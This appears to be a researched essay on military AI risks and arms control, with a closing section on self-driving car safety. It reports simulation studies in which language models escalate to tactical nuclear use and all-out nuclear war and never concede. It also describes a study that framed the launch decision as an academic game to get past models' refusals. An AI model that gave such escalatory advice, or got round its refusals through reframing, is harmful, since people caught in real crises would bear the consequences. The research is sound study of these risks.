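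In the most detailed simulation so far, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). The models played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then simultaneously chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

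| Model | Nuclear signalling, such as alerts | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each percentage is the share of a model's games in which it reached that level. Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for the battlefield, while strategic strikes hit an enemy's homeland. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly. When one side took a nuclear step, the other reduced its level of violence only 25 percent of the time.

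Payne also built in accidents, in which the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began this way. It had chosen a "final nuclear warning" in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the program raised both choices to the top of the scale. Gemini started its all-out war deliberately. This supports the concern that accidents are most dangerous when both sides are already close to all-out war, but the games can't show how often real accidents happen, because Payne set their frequency.

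In games with no deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost every game against the other models, but in games with a deadline it used them every time. A government that had tested it only without deadlines might have concluded that it was reliably cautious. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the particular scenarios they came with.

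A larger but simpler experiment found much more restraint. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on many variations of 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations, asking each question five times and collecting about 380,000 answers. On the escalation questions, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in between 8 and 22 percent. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of these questions, and for 24 percent it recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others.

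The models' answers also depended on which country they were advising. They recommended a nuclear threat or strike 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and about 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some states do plan to threaten nuclear use early.

### What a simulation cannot show

Payne's models used tactical nuclear weapons in most of their games, while the models tested by Jensen and colleagues almost never recommended a nuclear strike. Payne's models played to win against opponents and had a history of earlier moves, whereas those in Jensen and colleagues' larger experiment answered one question at a time from a short list of options. Neither result estimates what a model would advise in a real crisis.

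*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) shows how strongly an experiment's design can affect its result. Nine models advised an imaginary country on a single decision, in a game where launching a nuclear weapon guaranteed victory and the enemy could not retaliate. The instructions said that the leadership expected to win and did not mention civilians or morality. Five of the models launched in nearly every condition, including when their side was about to win anyway. In that situation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one.

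Touchent then used English prompts but told the model which language to reason in. The model launched a nuclear strike in 93 percent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 percent when it reasoned in Japanese. Adding the instruction to reason in English had raised the rate from 40 to 93 percent. Touchent also presented the decision as a move in an academic game, because several models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. The launches are therefore weak evidence that a model would recommend a strike to a president, but the differences in launch rates are good evidence that small changes to a prompt can reverse a model's advice.

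The simulations also lack a reliable comparison with people. Jensen and colleagues did not put their questions to human experts, so they cannot tell whether the models are more warlike than a human adviser. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive. But human players in a war game know that nobody will die, and may behave differently in a real crisis.

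Most importantly, a simulation leaves out the steps between a model's advice and a missile launch. A government would have to adopt the model, officials would have to trust it, and a leader would have to follow its recommendation. The experiments can't provide the probability of a nuclear war, but they do give a defence ministry good reason not to assume that a model's advice will be restrained or consistent.

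The argument that military AI could cause dangerous escalation relies more on history. False alarms happen, leaders have little time to deal with them, and in 1983 one officer's judgement was an important safeguard. The strongest objection is that nobody has shown that AI makes the outcome worse. AI might catch a false alarm that a tired officer would miss, and no war has yet begun because automated systems reacted to each other.

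### One fault in many weapons

Harm can also come from ordinary mistakes that many machines repeat. Soldiers sometimes misjudge targets, but their errors are mostly unrelated, whereas a thousand drones running the same software may all make the same error on the same day. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, and a single fault, update or attack can cause it.

Suppose each of 1,000 drones has an independent 1 percent chance of attacking the wrong target. About ten will do so, and hundreds of errors are practically impossible. If there is instead a 1 percent chance of a flaw that makes every drone attack the wrong target, the average is still ten wrong attacks, but there is a 99 percent chance of none and a 1 percent chance of 1,000. Even if Arkin is right that machines will make fewer mistakes than soldiers, those mistakes could still happen at the same time.

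The best-known example of such repeated error is the Patriot, an American air-defence system, during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the system had misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The rules for recognising such missiles were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and had been trained to trust the system.

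A few days later, the pilot of an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft. On April 2 another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a commander had ordered the launchers made ready but had not given an order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

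A 2005 report by the US Defense Science Board on the Patriot's performance found that the system had operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions over an area with some 60 Patriot units, so those units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With so many chances for a mistake, an error rate close to zero was still enough to kill three people.

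The Patriot cases are only partly a common-mode failure, because the system misidentified the two aircraft in different ways. Human supervisors were present both times, so the cases are better evidence that supervision can fail repeatedly when people trust a machine and have only seconds to check it. Each unit had a limited number of missiles, which limited how many aircraft it could shoot down.

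A modern force could repeat a mistake far more often. One company wrote the targeting software for all 10,000 of the Hornets that Ukraine used in three months. If an update made the software confuse buses with army trucks, every Hornet launched before someone noticed would have the same fault. Someone would probably notice, perhaps after dozens of strikes, and could ground the rest. To cause a catastrophe without any action by the enemy, a fault would have to stay hidden until a huge number of weapons acted at once. An attacker who had secretly gained control of the software might be able to arrange that, but there is no public record of anyone doing it on such a scale.

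### The school in Minab

The most serious recent case in which AI may have played a part is the strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, which killed about 120 children in February 2026, as the US-Israeli war on Iran began. American forces had listed the school as a military facility. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes how the military was choosing its targets. Maven, a targeting system made by the American company Palantir, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds.

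People disagree about whether AI contributed to the deaths. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

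Outdated intelligence could have led to the same strike without any AI, as it has in earlier wars. If AI contributed, it may have sped up targeting so much that nobody had time to look at a recent photograph of the building. If a military struck 1,000 targets a day and 99 percent were correct, it would still hit ten wrong places each day. The Pentagon's records would show how long anyone spent reviewing this target and what they checked.

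The deaths in Minab were a grave and irreversible harm, but not a catastrophe in the sense of mass death on a national or global scale. The strike is a strong reason to regulate target-recommendation software, whether or not such software could cause a catastrophe. If a human made the final decision, as Amodei said, a ban on autonomous weapons would not have prevented the strike.

### Which danger has the best evidence?

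Nuclear escalation is the best-supported route to catastrophe. Nuclear warheads already exist and there was a false alarm in 1983, so AI would only have to make an existing danger somewhat worse. It is still unknown whether AI would increase that danger on balance, or by how much.

The case that drones could be used for mass killing is much stronger than it was in 2023, because at least one country can now make millions of drones a year. An attack on the scale of Hiroshima looks feasible for a state with several hundred thousand drones that reliably choose their own targets. The evidence that drones could kill a million people is considerably weaker, and no army is known to have operated anywhere near the necessary number of autonomous drones.

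Repeated accidents are the best documented danger, but the least likely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. The Patriot killed three people before its operators changed how they used it, and the Minab disaster, which killed far more, was still local. Such accidents could do far more harm if they caused a conflict to escalate. In 2003 the F-16 pilot who fired on the Patriot radar was on the same side as its crew, and the exchange went no further. Had the pilot been an enemy, the pilot's government might have responded with a larger attack.

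## Whether precaution can work when rival states may refuse it

A government may accept that autonomous weapons could contribute to a catastrophe and still build them, because its rivals might build them anyway. Thierer gave that possibility as a reason for the United States to match its adversaries' capabilities. Whether he is right depends on how much a country loses by holding back alone, and on whether it would find out in time that a rival had cheated.

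### When restraint is safe

Suppose two rival states, A and B, each decide whether to build a certain kind of autonomous weapon. The numbers below are invented and show how good each outcome is for each state, with A's number first.

| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by building, whether or not B builds. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B restrains itself, and 1 instead of 0 if B builds. B is in the same position, so both build and each gets 1, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both restrained themselves. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A state that restrains itself alone gets 0, the worst result.

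But the numbers differ from weapon to weapon. Building alone is worth less if the other side can defend itself by other means, such as jamming. The result when both build may also be lower than 1. Sauer quotes the researcher Jürgen Altmann, who wrote in 2004 that autonomous weapons "would create strong pressures for fast attack if both opponents have got them". A state that could lose its weapons in the first minutes of a war has a reason to use them first, so a second arsenal may make both countries less safe.

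Keeping mutual restraint at 3 and lone restraint at 0, these two changes produce four cases:

| Value of building alone | Value to each if both build | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | Build, whatever B does |
| 2 | 1 | Restrain if B probably will |
| 4 | −1 | Do the opposite of B |
| 2 | −1 | Restrain, whatever B does |

In the second case, the outcome depends on how much each state trusts the other. If A thinks B will restrain with probability *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* to A on average, and building is worth 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is better only if *p* is above one half, so two states that would each keep an agreement if the other did may still arm because each doubts the other.

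The guns that protect warships from missiles probably belong in the first row, because a navy needs them whatever its rival does. A machine that launches nuclear missiles without human approval probably belongs in the last. It adds little to a country's defence if enough of the country's missiles would survive an attack. It also creates a new way to start a war by accident. Weapons that pick out people by their body heat are harder to place. An army facing these weapons could often respond with piloted drones, nets and jammers, which would put the weapons in the second row, but soldiers who have to fight under heavy jamming may disagree with that placement.

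This is more information than maximin uses, so the table can sometimes give an answer when both choices could end in disaster. Using it still requires judging how the other side will behave.

### How inspections change the result

Inspections can make restraint worthwhile even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both states have agreed not to build the weapon, and inspectors have a probability *q* of discovering a secret programme early enough for the other side to catch up. A cheat who gets caught ends up with 1, because both sides then build. One who escapes detection gets 4. On average, cheating is worth:

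*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 4 = 4 − 3*q*

Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so cheating is the worse choice once *q* is above one third. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating without catching every cheater. More useful weapons require better inspections. If building alone were worth 10, cheating would be worth 10 − 9*q*, and *q* would have to be above seven ninths, or about 78 percent, to deter it.

Timing matters as much as detection. A country that secretly enriches uranium usually needs months or years to make a bomb, which gives inspectors several chances to notice. An army, however, could make thousands of piloted drones autonomous overnight with a software update.

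The other side could do the same if it already had suitable drones and tested software. This would remove much of the reward for cheating, but only if the agreement banned the use of such software and still allowed states to develop it. Human Rights Watch and IHRC want a treaty to prohibit development and production as well as use, as the treaties on chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions do. A ban on development keeps the technology from maturing, but when weapons depend mainly on software, it also makes it harder for an honest state to prepare for a dishonest one.

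### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) recounts. The Netherlands, which chaired the group, produced a "rolling text" and revised it from one session to the next. In September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate from that text, and a year later more than 70 supported using it.

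Supporters hoped that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, in November 2026, would start treaty negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Halfway through the conference, the campaign published a count headlined *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but the figure includes states that were only open to negotiating one. Human Rights Watch's earlier count of at least 129 supporters must include countries outside the CCW, which has only 128 parties.

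The conference ended early on November 21, after a night of negotiations, without a mandate for a treaty. According to the legal news service Jurist, the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and repeated its view that existing law is enough. The parties instead gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and will decide only after the drafting is finished whether it should be legally binding.

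The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, welcomed the mandate as "a significant step forward", while Stop Killer Robots called the outcome disappointing and the lowest common denominator (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules immediately. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (CNA, 2026) described the agreement as watered-down.

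The Swiss are right that the task has changed. In 2023 the experts were asked to formulate elements of an instrument, and now they are asked to draft the instrument itself. But the parties still have not agreed on its legal force, which was the main dispute. The United States and Russia gave up very little, because either can refuse a binding text in 2028.

### A treaty without the great powers

States that want binding rules could also negotiate them outside the CCW. Governments frustrated with its slow progress did this for the treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, so that no opponent could block them. Human Rights Watch and IHRC argue that a clear prohibition stigmatizes a weapon, which can influence even governments that have not joined the treaty.

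The landmine treaty provides some support for this. The United States never joined, but it largely stopped using anti-personnel mines for many years. The stigma against mines had less effect once countries felt threatened. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave the treaty because they feared Russia, which had never joined it. They concluded, in effect, that their restraint was making them easier to attack. The drones that now cause most of the casualties in Ukraine are more useful than anti-personnel mines, so countries in the same position would probably find it even harder to stay in a treaty on autonomous weapons.

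The argument about rivals does not apply to every use of these weapons. A government that promises not to turn autonomous drones on its own citizens gives no advantage to a foreign army. The treaty that Human Rights Watch and IHRC propose would cover such attacks because its general obligation is based on control over "the use of force", a term that applies to policing as well as war. A ruler who planned a massacre would probably ignore the treaty, but member states could still refuse to sell that ruler the drones.

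### Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

Past arms control worked best when a weapon required scarce materials, outsiders could see the facilities that made it, or armies did not much want it.

| Weapons | Scarce materials | Visible facilities | Military value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Yes, enriched uranium or plutonium | Mostly, such as reactors and enrichment plants | Very high |
| Chemical | Partly, since some ingredients have few other uses | Partly, since civilian plants can look similar | Limited against troops with protective equipment |
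| Biological | No | No, a small laboratory may be enough | Limited, because germs act slowly and are hard to aim |
| Autonomous | No, commercial chips and cameras will do | No, ordinary drone factories can make them | High and rising |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliges the five established nuclear powers to pursue disarmament, but nuclear weapons are extremely valuable to the states that have them, and none of the five has disarmed. The treaty has done more to stop other states from building a bomb, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. The fissile material is difficult to make, and the International Atomic Energy Agency can measure how much of it a country has.

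The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its members to destroy their production facilities as well as their weapons, and inspectors can watch them do it. The United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile in 2023, though most armies had already concluded that poison gas was of little use against an enemy with masks. The convention has not stopped all cheating. Syria joined in 2013 and used chemical weapons afterwards.

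Biological weapons show that restraint can be fairly safe even when a rival cheats. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and three years later states agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly expanded its own programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the Soviet government blamed bad meat. Yet the United States lost little by keeping the agreement, because it could deter an attack with nuclear weapons and did not need biological weapons of its own.

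Autonomous weapons are especially hard to bring under arms control because they are becoming very useful to armies, as nuclear weapons are, and are almost as hard for outsiders to detect as a biological weapons laboratory. Sauer concedes that armies will find autonomy's military value hard to give up, but he thinks regulation is feasible and imperative because the strategic and ethical risks outweigh the military benefits. If he is right, all states would gain from an agreement, but each could still have a reason to cheat, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

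The comparison is less discouraging for narrower rules. States could ban weapons that hunt people or could start a nuclear war, and still keep other weapons that select their own targets. An attack with hundreds of thousands of drones would also require warehouses, trucks and launch sites, which satellites and spies have some chance of finding.

### Why autonomy is hard to verify

A piloted drone and an autonomous one may have the same camera, processor and explosive charge. The difference is whether the software requires a person to choose the target. An inspector who examined the drone could not know what software the army would install after the inspection.

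Armies would also refuse to show their software to an inspector, because an enemy who understood how a weapon recognises a tank could disguise a tank to fool it. Even if inspectors had access, it might not be enough. A system that has learned to recognise targets from data consists largely of millions of numbers, and nobody can tell what it will attack just by reading them. Tests would show only how the software the army chose to provide behaves in the situations the inspectors thought of.

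Outsiders cannot reliably tell from an attack whether a pilot or a program chose the target, since a drone diving at a truck looks much the same either way. The absence of a radio signal is weak evidence that a program chose the target, because Ukraine's fibre-optic drones have a pilot but need no radio link.

### What inspectors could check instead

Inspectors can count and measure hardware. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, limited the number of tanks, artillery pieces, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons each side could keep, and inspectors visited bases to count them. A similar agreement could limit the range and explosive charge of attack drones, or the number that one vehicle can launch at once. Such limits would reduce the damage from a swarm, and nobody would have to establish how autonomous it was. However, small drones are much easier to hide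 than tanks, and armies at war would resist a limit that also restricted piloted drones. The European treaty eventually failed for political reasons, after Russia stopped taking part in 2007 and left in 2023.

States could also show one another how people control their weapons. Observers at a military exercise could see how many operators supervise a group of drones, how long each has to approve a strike and whether the order to abort works. An army might behave differently in war, but one with 50 trained operators for 10,000 attack drones could hardly claim that a person would carefully consider every target.

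In 2013 Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud suggested another possibility, that armies keep secure records showing that a human had authorised each attack. A state could keep each record private and give an international body only its hash, a short code calculated from the record by a mathematical function. If someone later accused the state of letting a machine choose the target, it could hand over the record and investigators could calculate the hash again. Changing even one letter would produce a different hash, so they would know if anyone had altered the record.

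A matching code would prove only that nobody had changed the record since the state submitted the code. The original record could be false, or it could accurately show that an officer approved forty strikes in a minute without looking at them. A state could also leave some weapons out of its records. Records would be more useful for investigating a disputed attack when the government involved wanted to prove its good faith than for catching a government determined to cheat.

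Because verification is so weak, the safest agreements are those a state would want to keep even if its rival broke them. A navy that limits how many shots its weapons fire on their own may benefit even if its rival sets no limit. A promise never to use autonomous weapons against an invading army would be much harder to keep if the rival had broken the same promise.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

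The case for restraint without verification is strongest for the decision to use nuclear weapons. No government will let foreigners inspect the computers in its nuclear command centres, so nobody could confirm that a rival had kept a human in charge. But a state gives up very little by keeping a human in charge of its own weapons. If its submarines can survive a first strike, it can retaliate hours or days later and does not need a machine to launch its missiles within minutes.

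Some strategists disagree. *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, a 2019 article by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin that Sauer cites, argued that faster enemy weapons could leave a president too little time to respond and that the United States might therefore need an automated system. The worry about time is reasonable, but spreading out the forces that must survive an attack, and the people with authority to order a response, would address it without the risk of a false alarm launching the missiles.

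Governments have endorsed human control several times, in different words. At a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 of the 100 countries present pledged to keep human control and involvement for "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* reported that China did not. Two months later, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House, quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that China's official summary included the same point.

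The Lima statement is narrower than the Seoul pledge. The phrase "all actions" in the Seoul pledge could include analysing radar data and preparing a list of options, while the Lima statement covers only the final decision, even if AI supplied all the information behind it.

*Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (The Star, 2024) reports that Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said neither country had been about to hand over such control and called the principle a good place to start. The two presidents were therefore promising to continue an existing practice, which made the statement easy to accept. It could still be useful if a later government were tempted to automate control of its nuclear weapons.

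In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. More than a hundred states voted for it, but the United States and Russia, which have by far the most nuclear warheads, voted against it. General Assembly resolutions on such matters are not binding.

### The US-China summits of 2026

The United States and China took up military AI again in 2026. The Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) reports that their leaders agreed in Beijing in May to launch an official dialogue on AI. Before that meeting, the South China Morning Post reported that the two sides might discuss the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons in more detail. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that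 in September the two countries agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

The next summit, in Shenzhen in November, produced a much broader promise, but apparently only a spoken one. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that President Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of what he said. In one, humans must be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

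The difference matters for autonomous weapons. Under the first version, a drone could not choose a truck to attack without some human involvement, while under the second it could, as long as a person had launched the campaign. Two fleets of drones that fired on each other after a false alarm might not count as a major operation until the fighting had already spread. Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons in either version.

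In its own account of the talks, China called more generally for keeping AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement on military decisions. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Without a text, neither side can show that the other has broken the promise, and their officials may already disagree about what it covers.

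In an accidental clash, the incident channel may be more useful than the promise. Each side only has to answer when the other calls, without revealing its software or trusting the other's intentions. Like any hotline, the channel would work best alongside limits on how fast the weapons could escalate.

### When a supplier refuses

AI companies can also restrain themselves. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use the company's Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger military systems.

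Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, with opposite results. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

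The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This is a problem for any supplier that wants customers to keep to its limits. A purely written limit depends on the customer's honesty. If the company can enforce the limit technically, for example by training the model to refuse certain tasks, the customer has to worry that the model might refuse in the middle of a battle. An army has good reason to want equipment that its manufacturer cannot switch off. But Anthropic has reason to want more than a promise, since it may not know how an army uses its model, as was the case after the strike in Minab.

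Suppliers face much the same choice as rival states. If one company refuses a contract and its competitor accepts, the army still gets the software and the first company loses the business. Refusal has more effect when the supplier is clearly ahead or its competitors set the same conditions. Refusal would also do little about cheap attack drones, which can recognise a vehicle with much smaller programs than Claude. Anthropic's limits matter more for software that recommends targets, but even there its limit on autonomous weapons may not apply if a human approves each strike.

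The Pentagon's defenders can reasonably object that a private company should not set limits on how an elected government fights. Anthropic could answer that companies don't have to sell their products for every purpose, and that Congress has not yet written the limits into law. The Senate committee's draft rule on human judgement would apply to every software supplier, so none would lose a contract for insisting on it.

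## What precaution costs and prevents in civilian robotics

Restricting delivery robots does not make a country easier to invade, so the worry about rivals mostly disappears for civilian robots. Restrictions can still lead to deaths, because some civilian robots may be safer than the people they replace. The case for precaution depends largely on how well society can deal with accidents after they happen.

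Responding to harm after it occurs works fairly well for ordinary robot accidents. A delivery robot that hits a pedestrian may break her hip, but the collision does not spread to robots in other cities. Witnesses and the robot's cameras provide evidence of what happened. The operator's insurer pays, and will charge more next year if the fleet keeps hitting people. If the design is at fault, the manufacturer can recall every robot of that type. Hijacked robots might not fit this pattern, and an accidental clash between two navies' weapons certainly doesn't, because most insurance policies exclude war and neither navy can recall the other's drones.

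Self-driving cars are the best test of whether precaution is worthwhile when the possible harm is local. They are heavy and fast enough to kill, and one company's cars have now driven enough miles to produce useful statistics.

### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

Kalra and Groves, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tried to work out how safe self-driving cars should be before people can buy them. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017) describes a model that compares annual road deaths in a future with the cars and one without them. Users choose the inputs, such as how fast the cars spread, how safe they are at first and how quickly they improve.

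In a simplified calculation, self-driving cars reduce road deaths by their share of all miles driven multiplied by how much safer they are than human drivers. If they drive 10 percent of the miles and are 10 percent safer, deaths fall by only 1 percent. If they drive 80 percent of the miles and are 90 percent safer, deaths fall by 72 percent. Early release therefore saves few lives at first. Most of the gain comes later, if releasing the cars early makes them common and very safe sooner.

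RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the scenarios:

| | Early release | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% safer than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved in the US by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths in this comparison, even after counting the people who die in crashes of imperfect self-driving cars. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, and early release saved more lives in the long term in all of them and in the short term in most.

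The result depends heavily on how the cars learn. In the first scenario, they become about 90 percent safer than human drivers by 2035, helped by experience on the road. Kalra and Groves accepted that waiting might lead to few additional deaths if cars could improve quickly without widespread use, but they thought this implausible. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, has since come close to improving this way. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, less than a hundredth of one percent of the distance Americans drive in a year. Waymo reports about 80 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

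If a company can improve that much with a few thousand cars, limits on fleet size may lead to far fewer avoidable deaths than the model predicts. A ban would prevent much of that improvement, because Waymo's cars did much of their learning on public roads. RAND's two scenarios leave out the option of allowing small fleets early and larger ones as the evidence improves.

A second difficulty is that nobody could have known in 2020 whether a car was 10 percent safer. American drivers in the cities where Waymo operates are involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. Suppose a fleet drives far enough that human drivers would have had *N* fatal crashes. A car that is 10 percent safer will have *N*/10 fewer, but chance alone typically moves the count by about √*N*. To have even odds of passing a standard statistical test (95 percent confidence, one-sided), the fleet needs:

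*N*/10 = 1.645 × √*N*, so *N* ≈ 270

That means about 12 billion miles, roughly 45 times as far as Waymo had driven by June 2026. RAND had warned that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries, and called for rules that change as the technology does. A drop in deaths is hard to demonstrate, but a large drop in injuries is much easier to detect because injuries are more common.

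Kalra also said that a public backlash against one crash could halt the industry and cause more deaths than any delay would. She thought the right threshold was probably between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. Uber stopped testing for a time after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and later sold its self-driving business. In 2023 a robotaxi made by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors abandoned the service in 2024.

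RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband co-founded Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and said he had no influence on the work. The research also went through peer review. A bigger reason for caution is that the model does not predict how the technology will develop, so the figure of 520,000 lives follows from one set of assumptions and is not a forecast.

### Crash rates of driverless cars

The best independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with the crash reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. These include scrapes that no ordinary driver would report, so the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have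 reported to the police.

They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower overall, with a statistical uncertainty range of 60 to 75 percent. It was 76 percent lower in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and it was slightly higher than the human rate in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles.

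Waymo's own comparison is more recent and covers over five times the distance:

| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | 271.3 million, to June 2026 |
| Comparison group | Human drivers in the same urban areas | Human drivers in the same counties, weighted towards the places where Waymo drives |
| Freeways | Excluded | Excluded |
| Crashes with any injury | 81% fewer | 82% fewer |
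| Crashes with serious injury or death | No separate rate | 95% fewer |

The 95 percent reduction means Waymo's cars had about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo has an interest in the result, but it publishes the underlying data and has described its methods in peer-reviewed journals. IIHS found similar injury figures, which is reassuring, although it also had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

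Neither comparison yet provides much evidence about deaths. Human drivers would have only about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, so the absence of any in the IIHS sample is weak evidence of a lower rate. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries because it considers its mileage too small for a separate result.

Some of the reduction in injuries occurs because driverless cars often carry no one. About half of the driverless Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty when they crashed. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared crashes involving all the American operators with crashes that human drivers reported to the police. The driverless crashes were less likely to injure someone, but empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of the difference. Putting fewer people at risk is a benefit, but it is little evidence of how well the software drives. Waymo also has 82 percent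 fewer crashes in which an airbag inflates, which empty cars can't explain because Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

Jang also found that in serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. This ratio does not show how often each company's cars crash. Only Waymo publishes the mileage needed to calculate that rate, and federal rules do not require other operators to do so. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its president, David Harkey, said that the present system cannot support continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Requiring operators to report mileage would be a precaution that costs little and hardly delays anyone.

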